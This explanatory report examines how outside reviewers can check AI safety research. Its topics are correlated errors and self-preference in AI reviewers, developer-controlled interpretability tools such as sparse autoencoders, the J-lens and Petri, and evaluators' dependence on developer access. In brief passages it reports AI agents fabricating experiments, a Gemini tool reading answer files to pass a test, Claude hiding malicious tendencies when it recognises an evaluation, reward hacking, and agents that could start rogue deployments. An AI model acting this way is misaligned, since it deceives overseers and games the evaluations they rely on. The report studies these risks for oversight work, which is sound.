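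Song worked alone and used Claude throughout, including to write the analysis scripts. An automatic matching program was used to determine whether a reviewer had found an error, and nobody checked it by hand. Song did audit the session records and discarded one round of Claude reviews. In that round, 92% of the findings appeared word for word in the script that had saved them to files, so nobody could tell whether they were genuine output from the model. A reviewer who lets an AI agent keep the records of its own checks could have the same problem.

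### What AI reviewers catch in real papers

A larger benchmark from November 2026 shows that the choice of reviewing model can matter more than whether it comes from the same model family as the author. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. Twelve AI review systems then looked for the errors, which ranged from subtle to blatant and involved citations, numbers, mathematics or general consistency. The table gives the results for three models, each with a one-sentence prompt and with detailed instructions.

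| Model | Astrophysics, one sentence | Astrophysics, detailed | Machine learning, one sentence | Machine learning, detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 60.5% | 61.3% | 63.9% | 81.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.7% | 53.3% | 43.9% | 72.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.9% | 37.3% | 11.1% | 51.1% |

A reviewer who replaced GPT-5.5 with Gemini just to avoid using OpenAI's model on OpenAI's research would catch far fewer problems. Using both models would make more sense.

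Zubeldia and colleagues also measured how strongly different systems' catches of astrophysics errors were correlated, and found values from 0.2 to 0.54. The correlation between misses is the same as the correlation between catches, so these values fit the joint-miss formula. At these correlations, two checkers that each miss 20% of errors would together leave between 7.2% and 12.6% undetected. But several of these systems combine models from different companies, so the figures can't show whether models from the same company share more errors than models from different companies.

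Results were weakest for citation errors. In astrophysics, the best single model caught fewer than a quarter of them. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, could have downloaded the cited papers but never did. Skepthical, a system Zubeldia and colleagues built themselves, always retrieves the cited papers and caught 46.7% of the errors. Requiring a check can therefore help more than using a better model with optional tools.

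Each of these errors was a specific mistake at a known place in the text. The benchmark doesn't test whether a reviewer would notice that an experiment lacks a control or that a safety benchmark measures the wrong thing. In AI safety research, those are often the more serious problems.

### Flaws the author model left behind

Tests that use planted errors may also overstate how well a sibling model finds flaws. An author model that checks its own draft will remove many of the flaws it can recognize. The flaws still in the finished paper are the ones it missed, and a sibling is especially likely to miss those too.

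The joint-miss formula shows how large this effect could be. Among flaws that the author missed, the share that the checker also misses is

$$\frac{p^2+r\,p(1-p)}{p}=p+r(1-p).$$

With $p=0.2$ and $r=0.6$, this is 0.68. Suppose the author model introduces 100 flaws, catches 80 of them and leaves 20 in the paper. Its sibling would miss about 14 of those 20, while a checker with unrelated errors would miss only 4. Yet both checkers would score the same on a test with randomly planted flaws, catching 80% of them.

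This is a simple model, and the value 0.6 is only an illustration. The effect would be smaller if the author didn't check its work carefully, because it would leave easy mistakes for a sibling to find. Still, the effect is a reason for caution about setups like that of Chen and colleagues, who used Claude Opus 4.8 both to do research and to monitor it.

Neither Song's experiment nor the peer-review benchmark could measure the effect, because AI models planted the errors on purpose and could presumably recognize them as errors. The benchmark does allow a rough check of whether models are worse at detecting errors planted by their own model family. A Claude model planted the astrophysics errors and a Gemini model planted the machine-learning ones. With detailed instructions, Claude's detection rate was 18.9 points higher on machine learning than on astrophysics, while Gemini's was 13.8 points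 higher. Each model did relatively worse on its own family's errors, but the 5-point difference could easily be due to chance in samples this small.

Zietsman (2026), an independent researcher, ran small tests that show what a shared blind spot can look like. Claude reviewed Claude-written code containing five textbook bugs and caught all five every time. Zietsman later gave four AI tools five functions that were wrong only under the rules of a particular industry. Each tool reviewed each function five times.

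| Rule that the code broke | Claude | GPT-5.4 | Gemini | Amazon Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reserve fuel for aircraft | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Boundary of the gas industry's day | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Order of medical diagnosis codes | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Ship identification numbers | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Electricity bills | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

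The aircraft code swapped the fuel rules for jets and piston planes. Claude defended the swapped rules as correct in all five reviews, so a sixth Claude review would probably have added nothing. Gemini caught the error every time. But none of the tools caught the medical coding error, and using more of them would only have made a reviewer more confident in the wrong answer.

Automated tests that stated the required behavior caught every bug. That comparison is unfair to the AI tools, since Zietsman wrote the tests knowing where the bugs were and chose obscure rules to find blind spots. Zietsman describes the results as directional and not statistically significant, but they still suggest that a checker of an AI-generated safety paper needs something outside the paper to compare it with, such as a plan written before the experiment began or the raw results.

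A better experiment would use mistakes that a model made without being told to. Researchers could collect AI-written papers in which people later found real errors, then test how often other models from the same developer and models from other companies catch those errors. The collection would leave out errors that nobody has found, but the test would be much closer to the problem reviewers face.

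### Whether models favor their own family

A checker could also detect a flaw and still score a similar model too generously. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the answers of 39 others to hard exam-style questions, without an answer key. All nine gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy (the correlations were then between 0.35 and 0.65). A large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the small Qwen model was right less often on a multiple-choice version of the questions (41% of the time, compared with 51% for the Llama model).

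Correlated errors could account for much of this apparent favoritism. A judge without an answer key compares each answer with the one it would give itself. If a similar model makes the same mistake, the judge will mark the answer correct, even if it has no bias toward that model. The damage to the reviewer is the same either way, but the remedies differ. Hiding which model wrote an answer might reduce favoritism, but it wouldn't fix a shared mistake.

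Two later analyses tested for favoritism more directly and found little or none. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalyzed an experiment in which five models chose between human and AI descriptions of the same product, scientific paper or film, where the same five models had written the AI descriptions. Żatuchin measured whether a model chose its own text more often than expected from the text's general appeal and the model's general liking for AI writing. Models chose their own text 1.9 percentage points more often than expected, with a 95% interval of −0.8 to 4.6.

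The study had an 80% chance of detecting a preference of 3.4 points, so its result makes a large effect unlikely, but it could easily have missed a small one. The five models date from 2024 or earlier, and they chose attractive text rather than searching for errors. Żatuchin runs a company that sells measurements of how AI systems describe brands, and discloses that the question bears on its business. The calculations use public data, so others can check them.

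All five models favored AI writing, choosing GPT-4's product descriptions over human-written ones 77% to 95% of the time, compared with 36% for human judges. A reviewer who switches from one company's model to another's may avoid self-preference but still have a checker that overrates AI-written papers.

Zubeldia and colleagues also found no favoritism in a separate part of their benchmark. Three models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, judged whether each AI review had identified a planted error. On astrophysics, the judges credited reviews from their own model family 1.4 points less often than the other judges did. On machine learning, the difference was 0.2 points in the same direction, with an interval of −1.0 to 0.7 that included zero. The test was sensitive enough to detect an average preference as small as one or two points.

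But the judges had a list of the planted errors and only had to match each review against it, so they had little need to use their own judgment. Another panel of models from the same companies had to decide without such a list whether a criticism was justified, and its members agreed with one another much less. The benchmark can't show whether favoritism appears in judgments of that kind, or when a model reviews a paper written by a model from its own family.

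*Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, January 2026) examined more than 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews from machine-learning conferences. At one conference, reviewers who used AI help rated human-written papers 0.25 points higher than other reviewers did, and AI-assisted papers 0.63 points higher. When Sharma and colleagues controlled for paper quality, they found that AI-assisted reviews were lenient toward weak papers in general and that AI-assisted papers were more often weak, so the extra 0.38 points do not establish that AI favors AI.

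Sharma and colleagues identified AI help from word choice, which doesn't reveal which company's model a reviewer used, so they couldn't test whether models favor work from their own model family. Their result still offers safety reviewers little reassurance, because reviewers most need to catch weak papers. Reviews written entirely by AI were worse, with ratings too close together to separate good papers from bad ones.

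Other studies do find that AI judges favor models from their own family. Two appear in Żatuchin's literature survey. Awuni and colleagues found an advantage of 3.4 to 8.4 points, and Philipp and colleagues, who compared judges with physicians, found one of 6.6 points for GPT models and 11.5 for Gemma models. Yang and colleagues tested 20 judges and found that eight favored their own output and nine marked it down.

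The evidence suggests that self-preference varies a lot between models and tasks and is often small. An average near zero could hide one model that scores related models' work too high and another that scores it too low. How much this matters depends on how the reviewer uses the model. A few points of bias will change little if the model only lists possible flaws for a person to check, but could keep some flawed papers from reaching a person if the model's score decides which papers people read.

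### Papers that look convincing

AI reviewers can also fail badly when they are not from the same model family as the author. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the BadScientist study by Jiang and colleagues, in which AI agents wrote papers about experiments that never took place. The AI review systems accepted up to 82% of these papers. Some of the reviewers raised concerns about integrity but still gave the paper a score high enough for acceptance.

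The 82% is the highest rate, not the average, and the agents were trying to deceive, whereas a developer's automated researcher normally runs real experiments. But the mismatch between criticisms and scores still matters in practice. A reviewer who has a model score 100 papers and reads only the ten with the lowest scores could miss the model's written warning about fabricated data in one of the other 90. It's safer to have the model list specific problems and to read every serious one, whatever the paper's score.

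In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) showed that style alone can raise a paper's scores from AI reviewers. They gave a language model a paper and an AI review of it, and asked for a rewrite. AI reviewers scored the rewritten papers 0.45 points higher on average, though the rewrites added no new science. AI-generated papers may get some of this advantage automatically, since a model has already written them in the style that AI reviewers score highly.

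Baumann and colleagues also found that AI reviewers' scores correlated at 0.49 with each other but only 0.15 with human scores. So when GPT and Claude both give a paper a high score, the second score adds less evidence than it seems to. The low correlation with human scores doesn't prove that the AI reviewers were wrong, because human reviewers often disagree among themselves.

Reviewers seem to find problems much more accurately when they can see how the work was done. Liu and colleagues cite an audit by Luo and colleagues of research that AI systems produced. The auditor detected problems with 53.7% accuracy when it had only the finished paper, and 81.5% when it also had records of the work. Many problems, such as running an analysis several ways and reporting the best result, don't show in a well-written paper. Complete logs may well be more useful to a reviewer than a better model, but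 usually only the developer can supply them.

### What the developer controls

Suppose the developer's model is accurate and shows no favoritism. The reviewer still depends on the company that runs it.

A company can change a model without changing its name. Song recorded the models requested from each company but not the exact versions that answered, so a change during the experiment could have gone unnoticed. In an eight-week review, one version might check the early papers and another the late ones. Zubeldia and colleagues point out that nobody will be able to repeat their benchmark exactly once companies retire the model versions it used. A reviewer should ask for a fixed version, save the model's complete answers and check a few of the early papers again at the end to see whether the results differ, which would show that something changed.

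Companies also give their models instructions that users may not see, and instructions can greatly affect how well a model reviews research. In the peer-review benchmark, researchers ran two sets of tests on Claude Code with the same model and tools, changing only the prompt. The detailed prompt raised its detection rate by 32 points on astrophysics and 39 on machine learning. The researchers wrote both prompts themselves, so this is not evidence that a developer has told a model to review the developer's research leniently. But a few sentences telling a model to be supportive, perhaps added to please ordinary customers, could plausibly make it a worse critic.

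Customizing a model for a product might also make it miss more errors. In Zietsman's tests, Amazon Q, which runs on a Claude model, missed errors that Anthropic's own Claude tool caught. Zietsman suspects that Amazon's extra training narrowed the model's knowledge, although the two tools also used different versions of Claude.

Refusals are a particular problem in safety research because papers on jailbreaks or biological risks contain material that a model may decline to discuss. The worst mistake would be to count a refusal as a clean result. Song's original analysis made a similar mistake by scoring 14 sessions that had crashed or produced unreadable output as reviews that found nothing. If a model refuses 30 of 500 checks, all on papers about jailbreaks, the reviewer could report that 94% of the checks were complete, but nobody would have checked the most dangerous material. A report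 should give the number of refusals for each topic, and a person or another model should read the papers that the first model refused to check.

The developer may also be able to read the reviewer's prompts, as it can when the reviewer tests its models, and here the prompts reveal the reviewer's doubts about the research. If a reviewer asks the developer's model whether a draft criticism is fair, the company could see the criticism before publication and start preparing a reply. Reviewers should therefore keep drafts and lists of suspected flaws off the developer's systems, even if they use its model to read the papers.

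Reviewers also sometimes lose control of a tool because of how they set it up. In one of Zietsman's trials, Gemini's software found the files that described the correct behavior and read them before answering. Zietsman blocked access to those files and reran the test. An AI checker with access to a reviewer's whole computer could find the answers to a calibration test and look far better than it is.

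### Anthropic Insights

Anthropic Insights, from August 2026, combines these problems. Outside teams asked questions about conversations they could not read, and Claude answered the questions. This lets outsiders learn something from private conversations without seeing what any one person wrote, but they have to rely on Claude's account of the evidence.

When a model reviews a paper, a person can read the paper to see whether the criticism is right. A team that can't read a conversation can't check a model's review of it this way. It also can't give the conversation to another company's model for a second opinion, so it has to rely on the model Anthropic supplies.

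Correlated errors are a serious concern if Claude took part in the conversations it reviews, as it presumably did. For example, a pilot might ask Claude about reserve fuel and get the swapped rule from Zietsman's test. If a team later had Claude read that conversation to find out how often it gives dangerous advice, Claude would probably count the answer as correct, because it would still have the rule wrong. Asking again or taking a larger sample would not correct the mistake.

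Errors can also distort a total that looks reasonable. Suppose 1% of conversations contain harmful advice, and Claude catches 60% of these but wrongly flags 0.5% of the harmless ones. It would report a rate of about 1.1%, which is close to the truth only because its two kinds of error nearly cancel out. About 45% of the flagged conversations would be harmless. Now suppose Anthropic improves the model and the true rate falls by half, to 0.5%. If Claude's accuracy stayed the same, the reported rate would fall only to about 0.8%, and the team would conclude that harmful advice had dropped by about a quarter. Conversely, if a new version of Claude became worse at recognizing harmful advice, the reported rate would fall even though nothing had improved.

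An outside team could write some conversations with known problems, ask Anthropic to mix them in with the real conversations Claude checks, and see how many of the problems Claude finds. If Claude missed 40 out of 100, the team could estimate a miss rate of 40%, give or take about 10 percentage points. Some of the test conversations should contain mistakes Claude has actually made, since invented ones might be too easy for it. Someone both sides trust could also read a random sample of the real conversations under a confidentiality agreement. Or Anthropic could run another company's model, or an open-weight one, on the same conversations inside its own systems.

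The amount of checking needed depends on the question. Claude can probably give a fair estimate of how many conversations are about cooking, because errors in that estimate would be unrelated to how well it answered. If the question is whether Claude deceived or endangered users, a team that can't check any of Claude's judgments should report them as Claude's own assessment.

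## Interpretability tools released by developers

A reviewer can use interpretability to examine a model's internal computations rather than rely on the model's explanation of its own behavior, which can be wrong. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, recall earlier research at Anthropic in which a language model's description of how it added numbers had little to do with the method it had used.

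Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, gives another reason in the same collection. Today's models have to write out many of their intermediate steps on hard tasks, so reviewers can learn a lot by reading their chains of thought. As models become able to work out more before producing each word, the most worrying steps might never appear in the text.

Developers built many of the best-known interpretability tools and give several of them away. This saves reviewers a lot of money, but it also lets developers decide which models outsiders can study closely.

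### How a sparse autoencoder works

Each layer of a language model represents text as a long list of numbers, called activations. A single number rarely stands for a single concept. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) summarizes a common hypothesis that a layer has more concepts to represent than it has numbers, so it represents each concept as a pattern across many numbers, called a direction, and these patterns overlap.

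A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that tries to separate them. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, write it as an encoder and a decoder:

$$z=\sigma(W_{\text{enc}}h+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat h=W_{\text{dec}}z+b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here $h$ is the list of $d$ activations. The encoder turns it into a usually much longer list $z$ of $F$ feature strengths, and the function $\sigma$ sets most of them to zero. The decoder then tries to rebuild $h$ from the few features that remain. Training adjusts the matrices $W$ and the offsets $b$ to minimize

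$$\mathcal{L}=\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2+\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}}(z).$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes the use of many features, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. Some versions drop the penalty and keep only the $k$ strongest features. A person or, often, another language model then reads the passages that activate each feature and labels it, for example as "deception" or "French text".

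The sparsity penalty used to train an autoencoder can hide real signals. Suppose a signal has size 1, only one feature can represent it, and the penalty is $\alpha$ times the feature's strength $z$. Training then minimizes $(1-z)^2+\alpha z$, and the best strength is $1-\alpha/2$ for $\alpha$ between 0 and 2. With $\alpha=0.5$, the feature has a strength of 0.75. With $\alpha=2$ or more, its strength is zero, and a reviewer using the autoencoder would not see the signal.

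Whoever trains an autoencoder makes this choice and four others for its users:

- The model. A feature found in one model need not exist in another.
- The layer. An autoencoder for layer 7 may miss a concept that forms in layer 20.
- The training data. If the text contains few cases of a model deceiving someone, the autoencoder has little reason to learn a feature for deception.
- The dictionary size $F$. A small dictionary may merge ideas that a larger one would separate.
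- The sparsity, set by $\alpha$ or $k$.

### The same recipe with a different random seed

Even with all five choices fixed, two training runs can produce different features, because an autoencoder starts from random numbers set by a seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders with about 131,000 features on part of Llama 3 8B, varying just the seed. Only 30% of the features were shared across seeds.

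Gerasimov and colleagues found more agreement in a smaller setting. They trained 96 autoencoders on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, of which 64 could be active at once. They treated two features as the same if the cosine similarity of their directions (1 for identical directions, 0 for unrelated ones) was at least 0.7. On average, a feature from one run reappeared in about 75% of the others. Many features reappeared nearly every time, while a smaller group almost never did. The two studies used different models and dictionary sizes, so the 30% and 75% figures are not estimates of the same quantity.

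Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing stable features from the rebuilt activations damaged the model's predictions far more than removing unstable ones in a separate test. They removed four times as many unstable features to make up for how rarely those activate. Unstable features more often responded to fragments of words or punctuation. As a group, though, they covered much the same region of the model's activations in every run, so the autoencoders seem to have divided the same information in different ways.

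This is fairly reassuring for someone studying grammar or common topics, but less so for a safety reviewer, who may be looking for something rare. If a feature for concealing a mistake turned up in 30% of autoencoder training runs, a reviewer with one autoencoder would have a 70% chance of missing it. With five independently trained autoencoders, the chance of seeing it at least once would be $1-0.7^5$, or about 83%. Failing to find a feature in a single released autoencoder is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the concept.

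Finding a feature can also mislead a reviewer. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that autoencoders trained on models with random parameters, which have learned nothing, can still produce features with plausible automatic explanations. A reviewer can guard against this by running the same analysis on a randomized copy of the model, which requires having the parameters. Good overall performance doesn't show that an autoencoder's features are meaningful either. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) argues that autoencoders can behave alike without having learned the same features.

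### What Google and Anthropic have released

Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope is the best-known set of ready-made autoencoders. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) released the first version because the cost of training a full set was limiting research outside industry. It covered every layer of the 2- and 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models and some layers of the 27-billion-parameter model.

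The second version of Gemma Scope came out in December 2025. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes tools for every layer of five Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The tools include transcoders, which are similar to sparse autoencoders but learn to predict a model component's output from its input, so researchers can follow a calculation from one step to the next. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* adds that each autoencoder for a base model has a counterpart for the chat version. Safety reviewers need these counterparts because refusals and other trained behaviors are mostly found in chat models.

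Anyone can download these tools, but few have the resources to rebuild them. According to Endigest's automated summary of Google's blog post, the work involved storing about 110 petabytes of data and training more than a trillion parameters. The release does not include tools for Gemini, the model Google sells.

Outsiders also depend on Google to keep *Gemma Scope* current. Its team wrote in the announcement that it had "deprioritized fundamental research on tools like SAEs" (sparse autoencoders). In July 2026, Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* page still presented the version for Gemma 3, although Google had since released Gemma 4 models. A university group that wants ready-made autoencoders from Google may have to study the older Gemma 3 models.

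Anthropic's circuit-tracing code, released in May 2025, replaces parts of a model with transcoders and calculates how strongly each active feature influences later features and the answer. It then produces a graph of the steps that probably led to the answer. Outsiders can run the code on open-weight models for which someone has trained transcoders, including some of Google's. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) demo, Neuronpedia, a website for exploring models' internals, is adding circuit tracing for the new transcoders. Anthropic has traced circuits in Claude, but nobody else can reproduce those graphs because it hasn't released Claude's parameters or the tools it trained on them.

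Petri, also from Anthropic, tests a model's behavior rather than its internals, but reviewers depend on it in a similar way. One model, the auditor, simulates scenarios designed to tempt the model under test into deception, sycophancy or helping with harmful requests. Another model, the judge, scores the transcripts. *Petri 2.0* (January 2026) added 70 scenarios, along with measures to make tests harder for a model to recognize. Version 3.0, released in May, lets users change the auditor separately from the model under test. An add-on called Dish runs tests with the real system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and the software that surrounds the model in use. For an internal model, the developer may be the only one with access to these.

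Petri is a major part of how Britain's AI Security Institute tests whether models would sabotage AI research. In *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*, Mitchell (2026) reported on May 8 that Anthropic had transferred Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit. Anthropic said the move would help keep Petri independent of any AI lab and make its results credible.

The transfer removes Anthropic's control over future versions, but Petri still has Anthropic's original design. Anthropic has also used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, so it has had repeated chances to fix the problems Petri detects. A low rate of misbehavior on Petri is therefore weaker evidence about Claude than about a model whose developer had never used the tool. Reviewers can partly correct for this by writing scenarios Anthropic hasn't seen and by choosing a judge model from another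 company.

| Tool | What is open | Where it works | What outsiders can't rebuild |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope 2 | Trained autoencoders and transcoders | Gemma 3 models | A full set at this scale, or the equivalent for Gemini |
| Circuit-tracing code | Software | Open-weight models with transcoders | Anthropic's graphs of Claude |
| Petri 3.0 | Software and test scenarios | Any language model the user can query | Realistic tests that need a developer's private prompts and software |

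### From open tools to closed findings

These releases influence which questions outsiders can ask. Google chooses a model small enough to publish and trains tools for it. Researchers who can't afford to train their own tools then study that model, as *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* did with Gemma Scope 2. Over time, outsiders learn a lot about Gemma, but to judge whether Claude or Gemini is safe, they must either assume that findings about Gemma also apply to those models or rely on the developer's own research.

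In Anthropic's July 2026 paper *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues claim that models keep a small set of internal concepts that they can report, hold in mind and reason with, while most of their processing does not involve these concepts. The term "global workspace" comes from a neuroscientific theory of consciousness, but Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether models have experiences.

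Their tool is the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. For each layer $\ell$, they calculate how a small change in the activations $h_\ell$ at one position in the text would change the model's final activations there and at later positions. They average this over positions and 1,000 prompts:

$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}_{t,\,t'\ge t,\,\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

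Multiplying a layer's activations by $J_\ell$ and applying the model's normal final step gives a ranked list of the words those activations would, on average, make the model more likely to produce, now or later.

In one experiment, researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a Spanish passage and replaced the model's internal representation of "Spanish" with that of "French". Claude answered "French" when asked what language the passage was in, but it kept writing in Spanish when it continued the passage.

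In some tests, the J-lens picked up words such as "fake" and "fictional", a sign that Claude had recognized an evaluation. When the researchers suppressed these representations, Claude sometimes showed previously hidden malicious tendencies. An outside reviewer who tests Claude through its API might see only the good behavior. Nanda cautions that this kind of intervention may partly just make the model less likely to say certain words, which would make the result harder to interpret.

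To repeat the experiment, a reviewer would have to read and edit Claude's activations and calculate the Jacobian from its parameters, none of which Claude's API allows.

### Outside tests of the workspace paper

Nobody outside Anthropic seems to have reproduced the findings on Claude, but several teams have tested the method on open-weight models. Anthropic gave Nanda an advance draft and invited him to review it. He and two junior researchers tried the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, with mixed results.

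| Test on Qwen | Result |
|---|---|
| Swapping a concept to change what the model reports | Weak but positive effect |
| Telling the model to hold a concept in mind | Moderate success |
| Concepts shared across languages | Replicated |
| Recognizing misspelled words | Replicated |
| Facts that take several steps to recall | Unclear |
| Planning in poetry; arithmetic | Failed |

The unclear result concerns questions such as "What is the capital of the country that makes champagne?" If a model works out France before Paris, replacing "France" in the middle layers should change the answer more than replacing "Paris" does. It did in Claude, but in Qwen replacing the answer always worked better. Nanda suspects that his questions were too easy, and says the failures on poetry and arithmetic may be due to experimental error or a weaker model.

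These explanations are plausible, but they show the problem with testing a claim about Claude on another company's model. If Qwen fails a test, the original claim could be wrong or true only of Claude. Nanda was still persuaded that models have a working memory of this kind, though he doubted some of the finer details.

Wang and Reid (2026), of Fin AI Research, examined Anthropic's paper without an invitation, judging by their account. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* reports their larger set of tests on Qwen and on two models that pass text through the same layers repeatedly. They found workspace-like behavior in all three. Anthropic had described one of its measuring procedures without releasing the code, so they wrote their own version. Two results they had obtained with a simpler procedure disappeared when they used this version. In another test, suppressing one direction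 in the model seemed to have no effect, but suppressing ten did.

The choice of tool can matter as much as the settings. Anthropic gave an automated auditing agent different interpretability tools. According to Nanda, the J-lens did moderately better than sparse autoencoders overall, but much worse at finding reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) than a competing tool that translates activations into sentences. He wasn't confident that the study's reference answers were correct. He recommends the J-lens for suggesting what to investigate and expects many false positives, so an alarming word in its output isn't enough to count as a finding.

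Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, explain what the lens tends to miss. For a direction $v$ in a model's activations, they show that the strength of the lens's response is

$$\lVert Jv\rVert=\rho_c(v)\,\rho_\tau(v)\,a(v).$$

Here $a$ is the average size of the effect that a small change along $v$ has on the model's final activations. The other two factors range from 0 to 1 and measure how consistent the effect is across contexts ($\rho_c$) and across positions in the text ($\rho_\tau$). A direction might push the model strongly toward an answer in half of all contexts and equally strongly away from it in the other half. These effects cancel out on average, so $\rho_c$ is zero and the lens shows nothing. A plan that a model follows only in unusual circumstances could be hard to detect for a similar reason.

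Ostrow and colleagues think these preferences explain several of Anthropic's results, but they take no position on whether the lens has found a global workspace. The lens also reads concepts as single tokens, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) and Anthropic's own paper both acknowledge, so it may miss concepts that take several words to express. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) proposes filtering out some of the averaged data to get a cleaner reading.

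These criticisms are the best argument for open releases, because outsiders could have criticized only the description of the J-lens if Anthropic had kept the method private. Anthropic published the code under a licence that allows free use, according to the model files in *jspace lenses*, an individual's release of lenses for five open models. Wang and Reid ran the original fitting code unchanged and had published their objections by September, two months after Anthropic's paper.

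Anthropic also added an analysis to the paper in response to a question from Dehaene and Naccache, the neuroscientists whose theory inspired it. They asked whether concepts enter the workspace suddenly, as they do in the human brain, or gradually. In the added analysis, Claude's middle layers settled quickly on one reading of ambiguous evidence. Dehaene and Naccache helped choose the question, but Anthropic ran the experiment on its own model, so readers have to rely on Anthropic's account of the result.

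### Tools from outside the big developers

Reviewers have other sources of tools. Neuronpedia lets people explore many models in a web browser. On July 10, *Welcome to the J-Space* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) announced J-lenses for 12 models on the site. The nonprofit EleutherAI publishes free software for training sparse autoencoders. A Northeastern University group maintains NNsight, a free library for reading and editing the activations of open models. Goodfire, the company that OpenAI reportedly considered buying, does interpretability work commercially.

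Most of this software is free, so the main expenses are computing and people who know how to use the software. Calculating a J-lens takes one backward pass through the model per prompt for each number in a layer's activations. If a layer has 5,000 numbers, the 1,000 prompts Anthropic used require 5 million passes. In Anthropic's tests, 10 prompts worked almost as well, which would require only 50,000 passes.

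Nanda's team tried the J-lens on a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters. Four prompts took about an hour on eight H200 processors. At an assumed rental price of $4 an hour per processor, those four prompts cost $32, and 25 would cost about $200. A set of autoencoders for every layer of a large model would cost far more, which is why outsiders still use Google's. Staff time is also expensive, because someone has to check that the tool works before relying on its results. Nanda says a coding agent reproduced the J-lens quite well from the paper, but he recommends testing the reproduction on questions with known answers.

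Cost is a poor reason for a developer to refuse an outside test of the J-lens on a closed model. Anthropic could let a reviewer run the published code on Claude inside Anthropic's systems, using prompts the reviewer chose, and release the ranked words it produces without releasing the model's parameters.

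## The threat of losing access to models

Even a reviewer with its own money and tools can't test an unreleased model unless the developer supplies it. A reviewer that falls out with one cloud company can rent processors from another, but only Anthropic can provide the next version of Claude. Testing an open-weight model instead is a poor way to find out whether Claude is safe.

Reviewers also need repeated access, because their findings go out of date as developers release new models. METR tentatively planned to repeat the exercise behind its *Frontier Risk Report* in late 2026. When it wrote up the first round, it was presumably hoping that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI would all take part again within the year. The companies had leverage even if none of them threatened anything, because METR could work out for itself that a harsh report might lose it access.

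*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) treats the threat of losing access as a loss of independence, even when nobody censors anything. Drawing on earlier work by Whittaker, it describes an implicit pressure on evaluators to avoid findings that might jeopardize future access. It defines independent evaluators as those who can choose what to test, publish freely, keep testing as new models come out, and attack a model in tests without risking their access. METR and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) can't count on the last two, because developers give them unreleased models voluntarily.

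Some government institutes have less direct access to models. Singapore and Britain led a 2025 joint exercise on AI agents. Kenya's institute wrote test tasks on fraud and phishing for it and translated data into Kiswahili, but Adan and colleagues found no record of the institute running a model. An institute in this position depends on both the developer and the institute that runs the tests.

### What METR disclosed

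METR has been unusually open about how this pressure affected its work. Its agreements for the *Frontier Risk Report* did not let companies approve the public report, an improvement on earlier arrangements that required approval for some reports. But each company could remove its own confidential information or withdraw silently. METR names four participants, and readers can't tell whether a fifth withdrew after seeing METR's private report on it.

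METR set a high bar for contesting redactions, and it publicly noted a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It acknowledges that several interesting details were removed without a note. It also tried not to invite obvious comparisons between companies on capabilities or safety, so the report does little to help readers learn which company has the weakest safeguards.

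METR left out some unflattering claims. A commenter on its summary read this as an effort to preserve relationships, and added that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation". The omissions could also be ordinary editorial judgment. METR mentions them alongside its need for good relationships, but doesn't give that need as the reason. It would help to know whether METR required equally strong proof for flattering claims.

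METR stands by its claims and conclusions, including the unfavorable finding that AI agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment inside these companies. The disclosure is better evidence that access affected the details than that it changed the main finding.

### When silence pays

Suppose a reviewer has a finding that the developer would dislike. Publishing it is worth 3 units to the public, and the reviews the reviewer hopes to do in future are worth 10. If publishing creates a probability $p$ of losing those reviews, its net value is

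$$3-10p.$$

At $p=40\%$, publishing has a net value of −1, so staying silent is better. At 5%, publishing has a net value of 2.5. The break-even probability is 30%. These values measure benefit to the public, so even an unselfish reviewer can have reason to stay silent. A reviewer that also counts its own salaries and prestige will value future reviews more and stay silent more often.

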